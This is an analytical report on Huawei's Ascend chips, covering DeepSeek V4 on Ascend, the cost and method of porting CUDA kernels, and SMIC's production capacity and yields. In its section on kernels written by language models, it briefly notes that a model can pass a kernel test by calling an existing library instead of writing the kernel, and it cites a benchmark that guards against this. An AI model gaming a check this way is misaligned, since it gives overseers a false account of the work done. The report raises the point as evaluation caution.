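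Shan and colleagues examined a trace of V4-Flash running on 950DTs, which logs what each part of a chip does over time. In the trace, Huawei's software kept the chips computing while data moved between them. However, the 950DT wasn't yet on sale, and V4-Flash is the smaller model. Huawei's published benchmark gives the time per decoding step, which isn't directly comparable with Nvidia's tokens per second because a step can yield several tokens and the number varies with the text. Shan and colleagues promised a like-for-like comparison with Nvidia's H200 and B200 in a later article.

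Nvidia's chips could run V4 on the first day without early access. Two widely used open-source inference programs, vLLM and SGLang, ran V4-Pro on them as soon as DeepSeek published the weights. Nvidia cited more than 150 tokens per second per user on a GB200 NVL72 rack. PyTorch, an open-source AI software project, reported about 2,200 tokens per second per GB300 chip in April and about 11,200 in June, both at about 50 tokens per second per user.

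V4's first days went less smoothly elsewhere. Nvidia's own inference program, TensorRT-LLM, had a bug that corrupted V4-Pro's output for more than a week. AMD's MI355X gave each user only one or two tokens per second at first, but AMD's engineers raised its throughput more than a hundredfold within 26 days. First-day speeds are a poor guide to how fast a chip can eventually run V4, and this presumably applies to Ascend too.

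TrendForce noted that several other Chinese chipmakers announced same-day support. The Hangzhou government's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026) reports that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had V4-Flash running on more than eight chip architectures that day, including those of Hygon and Moore Threads. Shan and colleagues counted only two software platforms, probably because they required usable speed. AMD's chip also ran V4 on the first day, but too slowly for paying customers.

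### Cloud services, supply and prices

Reuters reported that Alibaba's cloud business offered both versions of V4 on the day of release at DeepSeek's own prices. Tencent's cloud business did so from machines in China and Singapore. Reuters didn't report which chips either company used. A data centre in Singapore could well run V4 on Nvidia hardware, so the quick launches are better evidence of demand for V4 than for Ascend.

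DeepSeek was short of chips. According to The Daily Star, it charged up to 12 times as much for Pro as for Flash and blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity". Pro has only 5.6 times as many parameters as Flash and uses 3.8 times as many per token, so scarcity probably explains part of the price gap. Gordon (2026) reported in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* that DeepSeek expected to lower Pro's price as Huawei increased production, which Huawei planned to do in the second half of the year.

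The price fell sooner than that. DeepSeek introduced a temporary 75% discount in April and made it permanent on 23 May, cutting the highest rate from 24 yuan to 6 yuan per million tokens. Geo News (2026) noted that DeepSeek didn't say whether it cut the price because of a better supply of Ascend chips. Full-scale shipments were not yet due, so competition or more efficient software is at least as likely an explanation.

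### Whether V4 drove the orders

Reuters reported on 29 April, citing three people, that demand for the Ascend 950 had surged after V4's release. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were "reaching out" to Huawei about new orders, and two of the sources said that cloud and chip-rental companies were also trying to buy. However, much of the reported demand predates V4.

| Date | Event | Time from release |
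|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | TechNode reports ByteDance's plan to spend over 40 billion yuan on Ascend | months before |
| January 2026 | Huawei sends out 950PR samples | about 3 months before |
| 27 March | Reuters reports that ByteDance and Alibaba plan to order the 950PR | 28 days before |
| 3 April | The Information reports bulk orders and a 20% price rise | 21 days before |
| 24 April | DeepSeek releases V4 | – |
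| 29 April | Reuters reports inquiries about new orders | 5 days after |
| 1 May | The Financial Times reports the $12 billion forecast | 7 days after |

The bulk orders and the price rise came before V4's release on 24 April, so the release can't have caused them, but buyers may have acted because they expected V4. The Information's sources said that the three companies wanted the 950PR partly to offer the model, so V4 probably contributed to the orders of early April. It is a weaker explanation for the March plans, which followed successful tests of the chip, and for ByteDance's earlier budget, which followed the loss of Nvidia's H20.

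Orders placed after V4's release can account for little of the forecast. The Financial Times' sources based the $12 billion on orders Huawei had already received, and V4 had been out for only a week. On the fifth day of that week, the big internet companies were still making inquiries. Huawei also could build few additional chips for them in 2026, because at JP Morgan's estimate of eight months per processor, a wafer SMIC started on 24 April would become a finished chip in late December.

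V4 could have raised the forecast by pushing up card prices. The 20% increase reported on 3 April added about 10,000 yuan to each card. On the 750,000 cards that Huawei planned to ship, that comes to 7.5 billion yuan, or about $1.1 billion. Even if buyers' hopes for V4 caused the whole increase, it would explain only about 9% of the $12 billion.

It is harder to estimate how many cards Huawei would have sold without V4. The Information put the bulk orders at hundreds of thousands of cards, and some buyers might have ordered fewer. But if ByteDance really planned to spend 40 billion yuan, that alone could have paid for most of Huawei's planned 950PRs. In that case, Huawei would have sold nearly all of them even without V4, perhaps at a lower price.

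V4 had a clearer effect on later demand. DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for inference because it needs to serve the model, though most of those chips will arrive after 2026. The cloud and rental companies that approached Huawei in late April may also have placed orders, but most of the revenue from those orders would come in 2027.

### What V4 can show about other models

V4 shows that Ascend can run one of the strongest Chinese models from the day of its release. But Huawei had unusual help from DeepSeek, which gave it early access and worked with it on the software. If a developer tested its model only on Nvidia's chips, Huawei's engineers would have to start on release day, as Nvidia's did with V4. The time they then needed to support the model would be a better measure of CANN's maturity than V4's release-day support.

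The model's design also limits the comparison. A model with a larger key-value cache would be limited sooner by the 950PR's slow memory, and one that computes in 16-bit numbers would not benefit from the 950's faster formats. V4 also does not show whether a Chinese laboratory can train a leading model entirely on Ascend, because Huawei claims only that part of the smaller version's training ran on its chips.

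## Engineering evidence on moving software from CUDA to Ascend

A company that buys Ascend cards must move its own programs to them, usually with less help from Huawei than DeepSeek had with V4. The amount of work depends mainly on how much code the company has written specifically for Nvidia's chips.

### The layers of an AI program

Engineers usually write a model in Python using PyTorch, a framework that provides ready-made operations such as matrix multiplication. For each operation, PyTorch starts one or more kernels, small programs that run on the AI chip. Most kernels come from operator libraries that the chipmaker maintains, but AI companies write their own where speed matters most. A compiler translates the kernels into the chip's instructions.

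| Layer | On Nvidia | On Ascend | What happens to code written for Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model code | Python | Python | needs small edits |
| Framework | PyTorch | PyTorch with Huawei's plug-in | works for operations that the plug-in covers |
| Operator library | cuBLAS, cuDNN | CANN's libraries | direct calls to Nvidia's libraries fail |
| Kernels | CUDA C++ | Ascend C | engineers must rewrite them |
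| Compiler | nvcc | CANN's compiler | does not compile as it stands |
| Chip | tensor cores | cube and vector cores | compiled programs do not run |

The installation guide in *torch-npu 2.14.0* shows how to connect PyTorch to an Ascend chip. An engineer installs CANN and the chip's driver, then the CPU version of PyTorch, and finally Huawei's plug-in, torch-npu, with the same version number. When a model multiplies two matrices, the plug-in sends the job to CANN. A model that uses only standard operations may need little more than a new device name, "npu" instead of "cuda". A program is harder to move if it bypasses PyTorch, either with its own CUDA kernels or by calling Nvidia's libraries directly.

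The inference program vLLM, which ran V4-Pro on Nvidia's chips from the first day, also has an Ascend plug-in. To run V4 on Ascend, the plug-in's developers had to add a new attention routine, cache management and custom operators, according to vLLM Ascend's *Release Notes* (2026). The version with these additions appeared on 3 June, 40 days after V4. Full support for V4 on the Ascend 950 followed on 16 June, according to vLLM Ascend. Test code for Ascend may have circulated earlier, but a company that had built its service on vLLM probably waited several weeks longer to run V4 on Ascend than on Nvidia.

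### Porting a matrix multiplication

Suppose a company has a fast CUDA kernel that multiplies two matrices and wants a fast one for the Ascend 910B2, a version of the 910B. It can reuse the mathematical definition, the matrix sizes, the test data and the basic method. That method is to split the job into tiles and work through them, because the matrices are too big for the chip's fastest memory.

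The tile sizes do not carry over. Nvidia's H100 has 132 computing units. The 910B2 has 24 groups of cores, according to *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a set of kernel tests from Huawei. An H100 can finish 132 equal tiles in one round, but the 910B2 would need six, with half of its groups idle in the last. The new tiles must also fit Ascend's on-chip buffers. CATLASS, a library of kernel templates for CANN, includes a tool that searches for good tile sizes.

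The engineer then has to rewrite the code that moves the data. *MultiKernelBench* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a kernel that adds two lists of numbers. In CUDA, each of many threads works out its position in the lists and adds one pair of numbers. In Ascend C, Huawei's language for kernels, the program copies a block of numbers into on-chip memory, adds the whole block and copies the result out. Queues coordinate the three stages.

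Matrix multiplication has more stages. Some units bring data onto the chip and pass it to the cube, which multiplies the matrices, and another writes the result back. Gao and colleagues count six units that can work at the same time. If unit k is busy for a time t_k when the engineer writes the kernel in a certain way δ, the shortest possible time is

T_min = min_δ max_k t_k(δ)

A kernel can run no faster than its busiest unit allows, so the engineer looks for the version whose busiest unit finishes soonest. Suppose moving the data takes 60 microseconds and multiplying takes 40. A kernel that loads each tile while the cube multiplies the previous one can finish in about 60 microseconds, while one that alternates between loading and multiplying takes 100.

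Data movement limits speed in 63% of the 1,060 cases in CANN Bench, which cover many operations besides matrix multiplication, while the cube limits it in only 11%. Much of the porting effort therefore goes into planning transfers, where the original CUDA code helps least. Transfers on the 910B2 reach full speed only if the length of each matrix row is a multiple of 512 bytes (256 numbers in FP16), so other sizes may need special treatment.

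Many kernels combine a multiplication with other steps. In attention, for example, the chip multiplies matrices, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and multiplies again. Shan and colleagues explain that on Ascend, the middle step belongs on the vector cores, which are separate from the cube cores and run their own code. The engineer therefore has to write code for both kinds of core and coordinate them.

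Building the kernel was also harder on Ascend in 2025. PyTorch's tools can compile a CUDA kernel automatically from Python. Wen and colleagues found nothing equivalent for Ascend C, so they wrote scripts that put the parts of each kernel into the right folders and ran the compiler.

### Checking correctness and speed

A ported kernel rarely gives exactly the same numbers as the original, because rounding depends on the order of the additions. In FP16, 2,048 + 1 rounds to 2,048, so adding 1 twice still gives 2,048, while adding the two ones first gives 2,050. Testers therefore have to decide how large a difference to accept.

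Wen and colleagues run the new kernel and a reference version on five random inputs. They accept an output y if it is close enough to the reference value r:

|y − r| < 0.01 + 0.01 × |r|

This test is loose for small numbers. A kernel that returned only zeros would pass if every correct value was below 0.01. Gao and colleagues use a stricter test, which for FP16 requires the relative error to average less than 0.1% and stay below 1% for every value, and their inputs include infinities and very large numbers. They relax the rule for results close to zero, where even a correct kernel can have a large relative error.

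Software can produce wrong results because it lacks a feature, even when the chip's arithmetic is correct. A 2025 entry in vLLM Ascend's *Release note* lists a change to recover accuracy on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. The developers added support for reading the probabilities that a model assigns to the words of its prompt. The test needed this feature, and the chip had probably calculated correctly without it.

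Training demands more consistency than most inference does. Shan and colleagues report that DeepSeek wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of how many requests the chip processes together. DeepSeek accepted some loss of speed because the fixed order makes training more stable. A laboratory that moves such a program to Ascend has to preserve the order of additions as well as the speed.

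To measure speed, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AscendGYM*, run each kernel eight times, discard the first three runs and average the rest. Gao and colleagues also empty the chip's cache between runs, so that a kernel cannot benefit from data left over from the last one. They then give it a score:

score = (T_old − T_min) / ((T_new − T_min) + (T_old − T_min))

T_old is how long Huawei's existing kernel takes to run, and T_new is how long the new one takes. If the existing kernel takes 100 microseconds and the theoretical limit is 60, a new kernel that takes 80 scores 0.67. A new kernel scores 0.5 if it matches the existing one and 1 if it reaches the limit.

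### What the Ascend 950 changed

Reuters' sources on the March customer tests said buyers liked the 950PR's better compatibility with CUDA. Zuhair, in *Huawei’s Ascend 950PR AI Chip Just Won Over Chinese Customers*, attributes this to CANN Next, a new version of Huawei's software. It lets engineers write a kernel as many threads, grouped into blocks and warps (groups of threads that execute the same instruction together), as in CUDA. Zuhair says CANN Next does not translate CUDA programs, so engineers still have to adapt and recompile their code and choose block sizes that suit Huawei's chips.

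The new model also covers only part of the chip. According to *CANNBot-CAKE* (2026), which describes an AI system that writes Ascend kernels, the 950 keeps the 910B's basic matrix operations, and threads are available only on the vector side. Threads suit operations whose memory accesses depend on the data, as in recommendation systems. Matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of a language model's arithmetic, still needs code written specifically for Ascend. "CUDA compatible" may therefore describe many of a language model's kernels but not those that multiply matrices.

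Code written in the familiar style can still run slowly. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, tested a 950PR with 28 cube cores and 56 vector cores. A small memory test took 182 nanoseconds with 56 blocks and 391 with 64, probably because the last eight blocks had to wait for a second round. They also found many variants of the 950 with different numbers of cores, though some may exist only for testing. An engineer who tunes a kernel for one variant may have to retune it for another.

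A good port may also move work to a different part of the machine. Before computing attention in V4, the software divides the work among the cores according to the length of each conversation. Nvidia users commonly do this planning on the server's main processor, with an open-source library called FlashInfer. Shan and colleagues found that Huawei's engineers moved it to small general-purpose processors inside the Ascend chip, which avoids waiting for the server. A line-by-line translation of the Nvidia version would have left the planning on the server's main processor.

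### Open code and DeepSeek's release of 30 September 2026

Huawei began publishing CANN's source code in August 2025, so outsiders can now trace faults into Huawei's kernels and change those kernels. They also use the code for research. For example, 14 of the 17 kernels that Zhang and colleagues tested came from CANN's public libraries.

Engineers can avoid much of Ascend C by writing kernels in TileLang, an open-source language for describing operations on tiles. Its compiler produces code for different chips. TileLang's developers announced versions for Ascend on 29 September 2025. Tom's Hardware reported that DeepSeek published both TileLang and CUDA kernels for its V3.2-Exp model and recommended TileLang for experiments. AscendNPU IR's *TileLang接入* includes a beginner's example that adds two lists of 4,096 numbers on an Ascend chip and compares the result with PyTorch's.

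On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek released its own Ascend version of TileLang and five libraries matching those it had already published for Nvidia. DeepGEMM multiplies matrices, DeepEP moves data between chips, FlashMLA computes attention, DeepSelect filters data, and TileKernels covers more routine operations. *DeepSeek 开源华为昇腾基础组件* (杨, 2026) quotes DeepSeek as saying that every TileLang kernel it uses in training now has a fast Ascend version. *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限* (龙) adds that DeepSeek sees a simple, general language as the first step towards software that China controls itself.

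DeepSeek claimed that the libraries come close to the hardware's limits in several key tests, but its announcement gave no figures. DeepSeek also thanked Huawei's engineers. The two companies had worked together on a system of 128 Ascend 950 cards, according to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek开源昇腾基础组件* (2026).

The *TileKernels* library detects the chip and selects the right kernels, so developers can use the same Python code on Nvidia and Ascend (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). DeepSeek, with Huawei's help, has already ported the kernels to Ascend, so the library contains both sets. DeepGEMM-Ascend also keeps the original library's interface, 虎嗅网 reports, but companies must still tune and test a whole model before switching. The libraries save the most work for companies that run DeepSeek's models or similar ones, because anyone whose model needs different kernels still has to write them.

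TileKernels requires an Ascend 950 and CANN 9.2.0 or later, so the release does little for owners of older chips. A separate Ascend version of TileLang, tile-ai's *tilelang-ascend*, has been tested on the A2 and A3 generations, which include the 910B and 910C. The installation guide for Triton-Ascend, a version of the popular kernel language Triton, also covers those generations. A company that bought 910Cs in 2025 and 950s in 2026 may have to maintain two sets of software.

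In early December DeepSeek also published DeepInfer, the program it uses to serve V4.1 Flash to customers on Ascend 950s. DeepInfer supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips too. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), requests over two hours of operation averaged about 98,000 input tokens, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens per second.

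These figures come from real customers' requests, so they are better evidence than a prepared test. But the short wait depended on caching, because DeepSeek had already processed most of the input tokens and could reuse the results. If V4.1 Flash uses 13 billion weights per token, as V4-Flash does, one Ascend 950 at its FP8 peak can process only about 10,700 new tokens in 277 milliseconds. The reported figures also omit total output per chip, which buyers would need to compare costs with Nvidia's.

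### Kernels written by language models

Far more programmers know CUDA than Ascend C, so language models that write kernels could be especially useful to Huawei's customers. The first results were poor. In 2025, Wen and colleagues gave seven models 285 tasks for Nvidia, Huawei and Google chips and found that the models did worse on platforms with less code in the training data.

Specialised methods have since done much better. Gao and colleagues summarise several of them:

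- EvoKernel, a system that remembers what worked in earlier attempts, raised the share of correct Ascend kernels from 11% to 83%.
- AscendKernelGen, which involves extra training on Ascend code, raised the share of medium-difficulty tasks with at least one compiling kernel in ten attempts from zero to 95.5%. A kernel that compiles can still give wrong answers.
- AscendOptimizer made 127 existing kernels faster by an average factor of 1.19.

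In *AscendCraft* (2026), a model writes the kernel in a simpler language, and the system then translates it into Ascend C. The system produced seven kernels for loss functions, which measure a model's errors during training. All seven compiled on a 910B2, and six gave correct results.

These studies used different tasks, so their scores are not comparable. Some apparent successes may be false, since a model can pass a test by calling an existing library instead of writing the kernel. Gao and colleagues award points for speed only when they can trace the work to the new code. Their tests do not yet cover FP8 or FP4, the formats Huawei promotes with the 950.

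Zhang and colleagues gave AI agents up to 80 attempts to speed up each of 17 published kernels. About 70% of the combinations of model and agent software averaged a speed-up of less than 1.2 times. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached 1.69 times with the Codex software but only 1.05 times with Claude Code. Anthropic's Opus 5, running in Claude Code, made seven of the kernels more than twice as fast. The published kernels were evidently much slower than they could have been, at least for the input sizes tested.

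Opus 5 in Claude Code needed a median of 6.6 million tokens to make a kernel 10% faster, which costs $66 at an illustrative $10 per million. One AscendGYM kernel takes up 8.77% of a small Qwen model's computing time, so making it 10% faster would cut the total by 0.8%. For a company with 1,000 950PRs, that equals eight more cards, worth 640,000 yuan at September's price. Automated tuning can therefore be well worth the money, although the saving varies by model and engineers still have to check the results.

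### Training runs and complaints from users

Training is harder to move to Ascend than inference because it needs additional kernels and must run reliably on thousands of chips for weeks. Huawei's researchers reported in 2025 that they had trained Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, on 8,192 Ascend processors. They trained Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 processors and reached 30% of the chips' peak speed. These runs show that Huawei itself can train large models on Ascend.

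Outside Huawei, the reported runs are smaller in scope. Zhang and colleagues cite a July 2026 report by researchers who adjusted all the weights of DeepSeek's V4 models on an Ascend SuperPoD. Such post-training starts from a finished model and usually takes much less computing than training one from scratch. In May, 每日经济新闻 reported that the Chinese company ModelBest and Tsinghua University had released BitCPM-CANN, a model they had trained on Ascend for use on phones and similar devices. Neither project is comparable to training a leading model from scratch.

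In September 2024 the Financial Times reported that Chinese engineers found CANN unstable and poorly documented. Huawei responded by sending engineers to customers. This does not always work, as DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on Ascend showed, and Huawei cannot do it for every buyer. As 虎嗅网 points out, public code lets customers do more of the work themselves. Huawei's engineers have also acknowledged that they cannot keep up by hand. Gao and colleagues say that new models and number formats require more kernels than people can write.

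Shan and Patel consider Ascend's software already mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028, perhaps by 2027. Epoch AI, by contrast, judges CANN to be years behind. Both may be right, because Shan and Patel examined software that DeepSeek and Huawei had tuned together for the newest chip. An ordinary customer with an older chip and an unusual model may still have many of the old problems.

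### Developer counts and the cost of switching

The figure of more than four million CANN developers presumably comes from Huawei, and it is unclear who counts as a developer. If it is based on registered accounts, it may include students who took one course and engineers who use PyTorch without writing code for CANN. It doesn't show how many people are active or how many can write a fast kernel. A few specialists can matter more than the total. For example, DeepSeek's TileKernels, which other companies can now use on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, lists 16 authors.

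Switching also costs less relative to the price of the chips when the order is larger. If 50 engineers spent a year moving a company's software to Ascend, at 1 million yuan each, the work would cost 50 million yuan. That is about 0.1% of the 40 billion yuan that ByteDance reportedly planned to spend on Ascend, but 63% of the price of 1,000 950PRs in September. The largest buyers can easily afford the engineers, so they more likely held back from the 910C because of the delay and the risk that a service would run slowly or fail. Smaller companies have more reason to wait for others to publish code they can use.

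DeepSeek's libraries came too late to add much to 2026 revenue, since Huawei already had more demand than it could meet. They could add more to sales in 2027, when Huawei expects to have more chips and will need customers beyond the few companies that can afford large software teams.

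## Estimates of how many Ascend processors SMIC can make

The number of Ascend chips Huawei can sell depends first on SMIC, which makes the compute dies. In its published accounts, SMIC combines the capacity of all its factories without separating out its most advanced production, so analysts have to estimate Ascend output from other evidence.

### From wafers to processors

Most estimates multiply the same few quantities:

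processors = W × s × N × y × p / k

W is the number of wafers SMIC starts for advanced chips, s is the share of those wafers it uses for Ascend, N is the number of dies that fit on a wafer, y is the yield, p is the share of packages that work after assembly, and k is the number of compute dies in each processor.

N follows from geometry. For a wafer of diameter d and a die of area A,

N ≈ πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A)

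The second term subtracts the incomplete dies at the wafer's round edge. The formula gives about 143 dies per 300-millimetre wafer for the Ascend 950, whose dies are roughly 400 square millimetres, and 80 for the 910C, whose dies are 665 square millimetres. It gives 124 for the original Ascend 910, close to CSET's count of 120.

A wafer with a 40% yield produces 57 good dies. Each 950PR contains two dies, and Epoch AI assumes that 80% of packages work, so the wafer yields about 23 finished processors. The table shows what Huawei's target of 750,000 950PRs would require.

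| Die yield | Good dies per wafer | Processors per wafer | Wafers for 750,000 | Wafers per month over six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29 | 11 | 66,000 | 10,900 |
| 40% | 57 | 23 | 33,000 | 5,500 |
| 60% | 86 | 34 | 22,000 | 3,600 |

The last column covers six months because Huawei expected full shipments only in the second half of 2026.

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a SemiAnalysis study, provides the most detailed public model of SMIC's capacity. Its "conservative" estimate is that SMIC could start 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. "Advanced" means 7 nanometres and below. These labels refer to generations of manufacturing technology and no longer correspond to any one measurement on the chip. The 950PR target would take between 8% and 24% of the advanced capacity estimated for the end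 of 2025.

Other capacity figures are much lower. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC aims for a fivefold increase over two years, to 100,000 wafers a month at 7 and 5 nanometres, which implies a starting point of only 20,000. At that starting point, SMIC could still make the same 750,000 processors, but they would take between 18% and 55% of its capacity, depending on yield, and leave less for other customers.

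### Making small features without extreme ultraviolet light

A machine called a scanner prints a circuit by projecting a pattern of light onto the wafer. TSMC uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, for the finest layers of its leading chips. Export controls keep EUV scanners out of China, so SMIC uses deep ultraviolet light at 193 nanometres. A single exposure with this light can print lines no closer than about 80 nanometres apart, and SMIC needs some lines to be less than half that distance apart.

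SMIC gets around this by multiplying the lines after printing them. Its engineers print lines, coat them with a thin film and etch the film away everywhere except on the sides of each line. They then remove the original lines, which leaves two thin walls in place of each one. Doing this twice quadruples the number of lines. Ahmad and Wagner took apart a Huawei phone chip and inferred that SMIC had printed lines 128 nanometres apart to get transistor parts 32 nanometres apart (*Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, 2026).

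Each round adds several coating, etching and cleaning steps, and engineers need further exposures to cut the lines where the circuit has gaps. These exposures must line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres. An error in any of them can ruin a die, so the extra steps lower yield and add cost and time. The wafer also passes through the same scarce machines more often.

Ahmad and Wagner measured 113 million transistors per square millimetre on SMIC's N+3 process, slightly more than the 108 million on TSMC's N6, a comparable process that uses EUV. The most closely spaced wires on N+3 need two rounds of doubling, compared with one on N6. They conclude that SMIC's process is less mature and more expensive.

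### Which process SMIC uses for the 950PR

SMIC calls its successive 7-nanometre-class processes N+1, N+2 and N+3, and accounts differ on whether the 950PR uses N+2 or N+3. Tom's Hardware and Epoch AI both say it uses N+3, while TrendForce, citing the Chinese site Eastmoney, says only that N+3 is likely.

The teardowns concern a different chip, Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified its process as N+3 from the chip's structure and dimensions, and Ahmad and Wagner's measurements six months later gave the same result. The teardowns show that SMIC was producing N+3 chips in quantity by late 2025, early enough for the 950PR. Shan and Patel's October tests on a 950PR confirmed that it has two compute dies, but such timing tests cannot identify a manufacturing process. N+3 is therefore the best guess for the 950PR, pending a teardown of the chip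 itself.

The difference matters because N+2 is older and should have fewer defects. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicted in March that N+3 would not be viable for data centre AI chips, because the process was new and the dies were much larger than those in phones. Huawei put the 950PR into mass production the same month. TechInsights may still be right that the yield is low, but Huawei can tolerate a yield that would ruin a chipmaker competing directly with Nvidia, because Chinese buyers have few alternatives and paid a third more for the 950PR in September than at the start of the year.

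### What is known about yield

In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that Huawei had raised the yield of its latest AI chips to nearly 40%, from 20% a year earlier. TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025), which relays the article, adds that this made Ascend production profitable for the first time. TechPowerUp reported that Huawei and SMIC were aiming for 60%. That spring, Mizuho analysts put SMIC's yield at only about 30%, according to Wccftech.

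These numbers describe the older 910 series. If they refer to dies of 665 square millimetres, the simple yield formula e^(−DA), where D is defect density and A is die area, can convert them to yields for the 950's smaller die of 400 square millimetres. A yield of 40% corresponds to 0.14 defects per square centimetre, which would give a yield of 58% on the smaller die. Mizuho's 30% would become 48%.

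N+3 probably has more defects than the older process, so those conversions may be too high. Another estimate can start from Epoch AI's phone-chip illustration, in which only 12% of dies of 800 square millimetres would work if 70% of Kirin dies of 137 square millimetres do. The same rule gives a yield of 35% for the 950's die, or about 20 finished processors per wafer. But the 70% is an assumption, and Epoch AI made it for a Kirin chip on N+2.

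The definition of a working die is also uncertain. Shan and Patel write that only a fraction of the 950's dies and memory stacks meet the target specification. Huawei sorts both into grades and pairs weaker dies with weaker memory, whereas Nvidia grades only the compute dies. The yield could be far higher if it includes every saleable die than if it counts only the best. Huawei's target of 750,000 cards may also include many that run below the advertised speed.

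### Eight months from wafer to processor

JP Morgan's estimate of eight months to make a 910C consists of six months at SMIC and two for packaging and assembly into modules, according to 3DTested. The 950PR has smaller dies, but die size hardly affects how long a wafer spends in the factory, and N+3 has more steps than N+2. Eight months is therefore a reasonable guess for the 950PR too.

For Huawei to finish a processor by the end of December 2026, SMIC would need to start the wafer by about the end of April. SMIC had therefore started nearly all the wafers that could contribute to 2026 revenue when the Financial Times reported the $12 billion forecast on 1 May.

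The Financial Times' sources nevertheless said that the forecast could rise if Huawei expanded production faster than planned. In May, SMIC could still raise the yield of wafers already in the factory, and an improvement from 40% to 50% would increase output from 750,000 processors to about 940,000. It could also process Ascend wafers ahead of other customers'. If the whole process takes six months, less than JP Morgan estimates, wafers started in May and June would also count toward 2026.

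Because of this delay, processors finished during 2026 come from wafers started between May 2025 and April 2026. The capacity available to make them is therefore close to the 45,000 wafers a month that Patel and colleagues' model gives for late 2025, and most of SMIC's expansion during 2026 will not yield finished processors until 2027. Slow production also makes it harder to raise yields, because engineers who change an early step must wait months to test the finished dies.

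### The dies from TSMC

In 2024 and 2025, Huawei relied on Ascend dies from TSMC as well as SMIC. Patel and colleagues estimate that it obtained more than 2.9 million TSMC dies in violation of export controls, and Notebookcheck describes how it used a shell company to order them.

Epoch AI estimates that the purchase was worth roughly $500 million, or about $170 a die. At an illustrative price of $10,000 per wafer, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers, each with 58 usable dies out of the 80 that fit. That yield is plausible for TSMC, so the two estimates are consistent. SMIC would need about 90,000 wafers to make as many usable dies at a 40% yield.

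Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's stock of TSMC dies to run out by about June 2026. By their count, Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs with one compute die each, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs with two dies each. These processors contain about 2 million dies in total, and Huawei would have used about 2.5 million if a fifth of the packages failed. Even if all of those dies came from TSMC, about 400,000 TSMC dies would remain for 2026.

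The actual reserve was probably larger, since SMIC was making the same dies. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's 2025 production to be enough for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, more than Huawei had memory for. But they write that Huawei would have made far fewer Ascends without the TSMC dies, so these figures may include dies from both TSMC and SMIC. Either way, Huawei could make many of its 2026 910Cs from dies it already had. It can't use those dies in the 950, which needs dies of a different design, made from new wafers.

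### Phones, rivals and Huawei's own plants

SMIC's advanced lines also produce Huawei's phone chips. A wafer fits about 450 Kirin 9030 dies of 140 square millimetres each, and roughly 310 would work if Epoch AI's illustration also holds for this chip. The same wafer would make about 20 Ascend 950PRs. These would bring in 1.6 million yuan at September's price of 80,000 yuan each, while 310 phones at an illustrative 6,000 yuan each would bring in nearly 1.9 million. Both sums are revenue before the cost of the many other parts each product needs, but they help to explain why Huawei has not given the whole supply to Ascend.

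If Huawei sold 30 million phones a year with chips like this one, it would need about 8,000 wafers a month, more than the 950PR target requires at a 40% yield. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Ascend received a fairly small share of SMIC's capacity because small phone dies made better business sense. They added that SMIC could shift wafers to AI if Huawei made fewer phones. SMIC does not have to supply the whole Chinese phone industry, because Xiaomi and Oppo use phone chips made at TSMC.

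Other AI chip companies compete with Huawei for SMIC's wafers. According to 3DTested, JP Morgan estimated that Cambricon would get 300,000 to 350,000 large chips from SMIC in 2026, compared with 25,000 to 30,000 in 2025. If each chip uses as much silicon as a 950PR, Cambricon would need more than 40% as many wafers as Huawei needs to meet its 950PR target.

Huawei has tried to reduce its dependence on SMIC by building its own factories. Tom's Hardware mentions two dedicated plants with unclear ownership that could eventually exceed SMIC's current output on comparable lines. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei owns and runs a network of such plants. They estimate that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

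Spending on this scale shows that Huawei is serious, but it is not a measure of how many Ascend dies the plants produce. A new factory usually needs many months to install its machines and reach a useful yield, and Huawei would then wait another eight months for finished processors. The plants are therefore unlikely to have added much in 2026 unless they were already running in 2025. Using other companies' existing factories may be quicker. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to the Chinese foundry Hua Hong on the government's instructions.

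### Why the estimates differ

Past forecasts of Ascend production have varied widely. In early 2025, the Financial Times reported plans for 100,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs that year, according to TechPowerUp. Mizuho expected more than 700,000 Ascends in total. Patel and colleagues expected 805,000 and dismissed a widely reported figure of 200,000 as far too low.

The figures for 2026 are easier to compare when expressed as dies.

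| Source | Date | Processors in 2026 | Compute dies in them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg's sources | September 2025 | 600,000 910Cs and other models | up to 1.6 million |
| Huawei's 950PR target | March 2026 | 750,000 | 1.5 million |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | 1.5 million | 3 million |
| Patel and colleagues, with unlimited memory | September 2025 | over 5 million 910Cs | over 10 million |

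Bloomberg's figure includes dies that Huawei already had in stock and relies on Huawei's internal yield estimates, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. It therefore does not measure what SMIC would make in 2026. However, it comes from people who knew Huawei's plans, so it is valuable evidence of what the company thought possible in September 2025.

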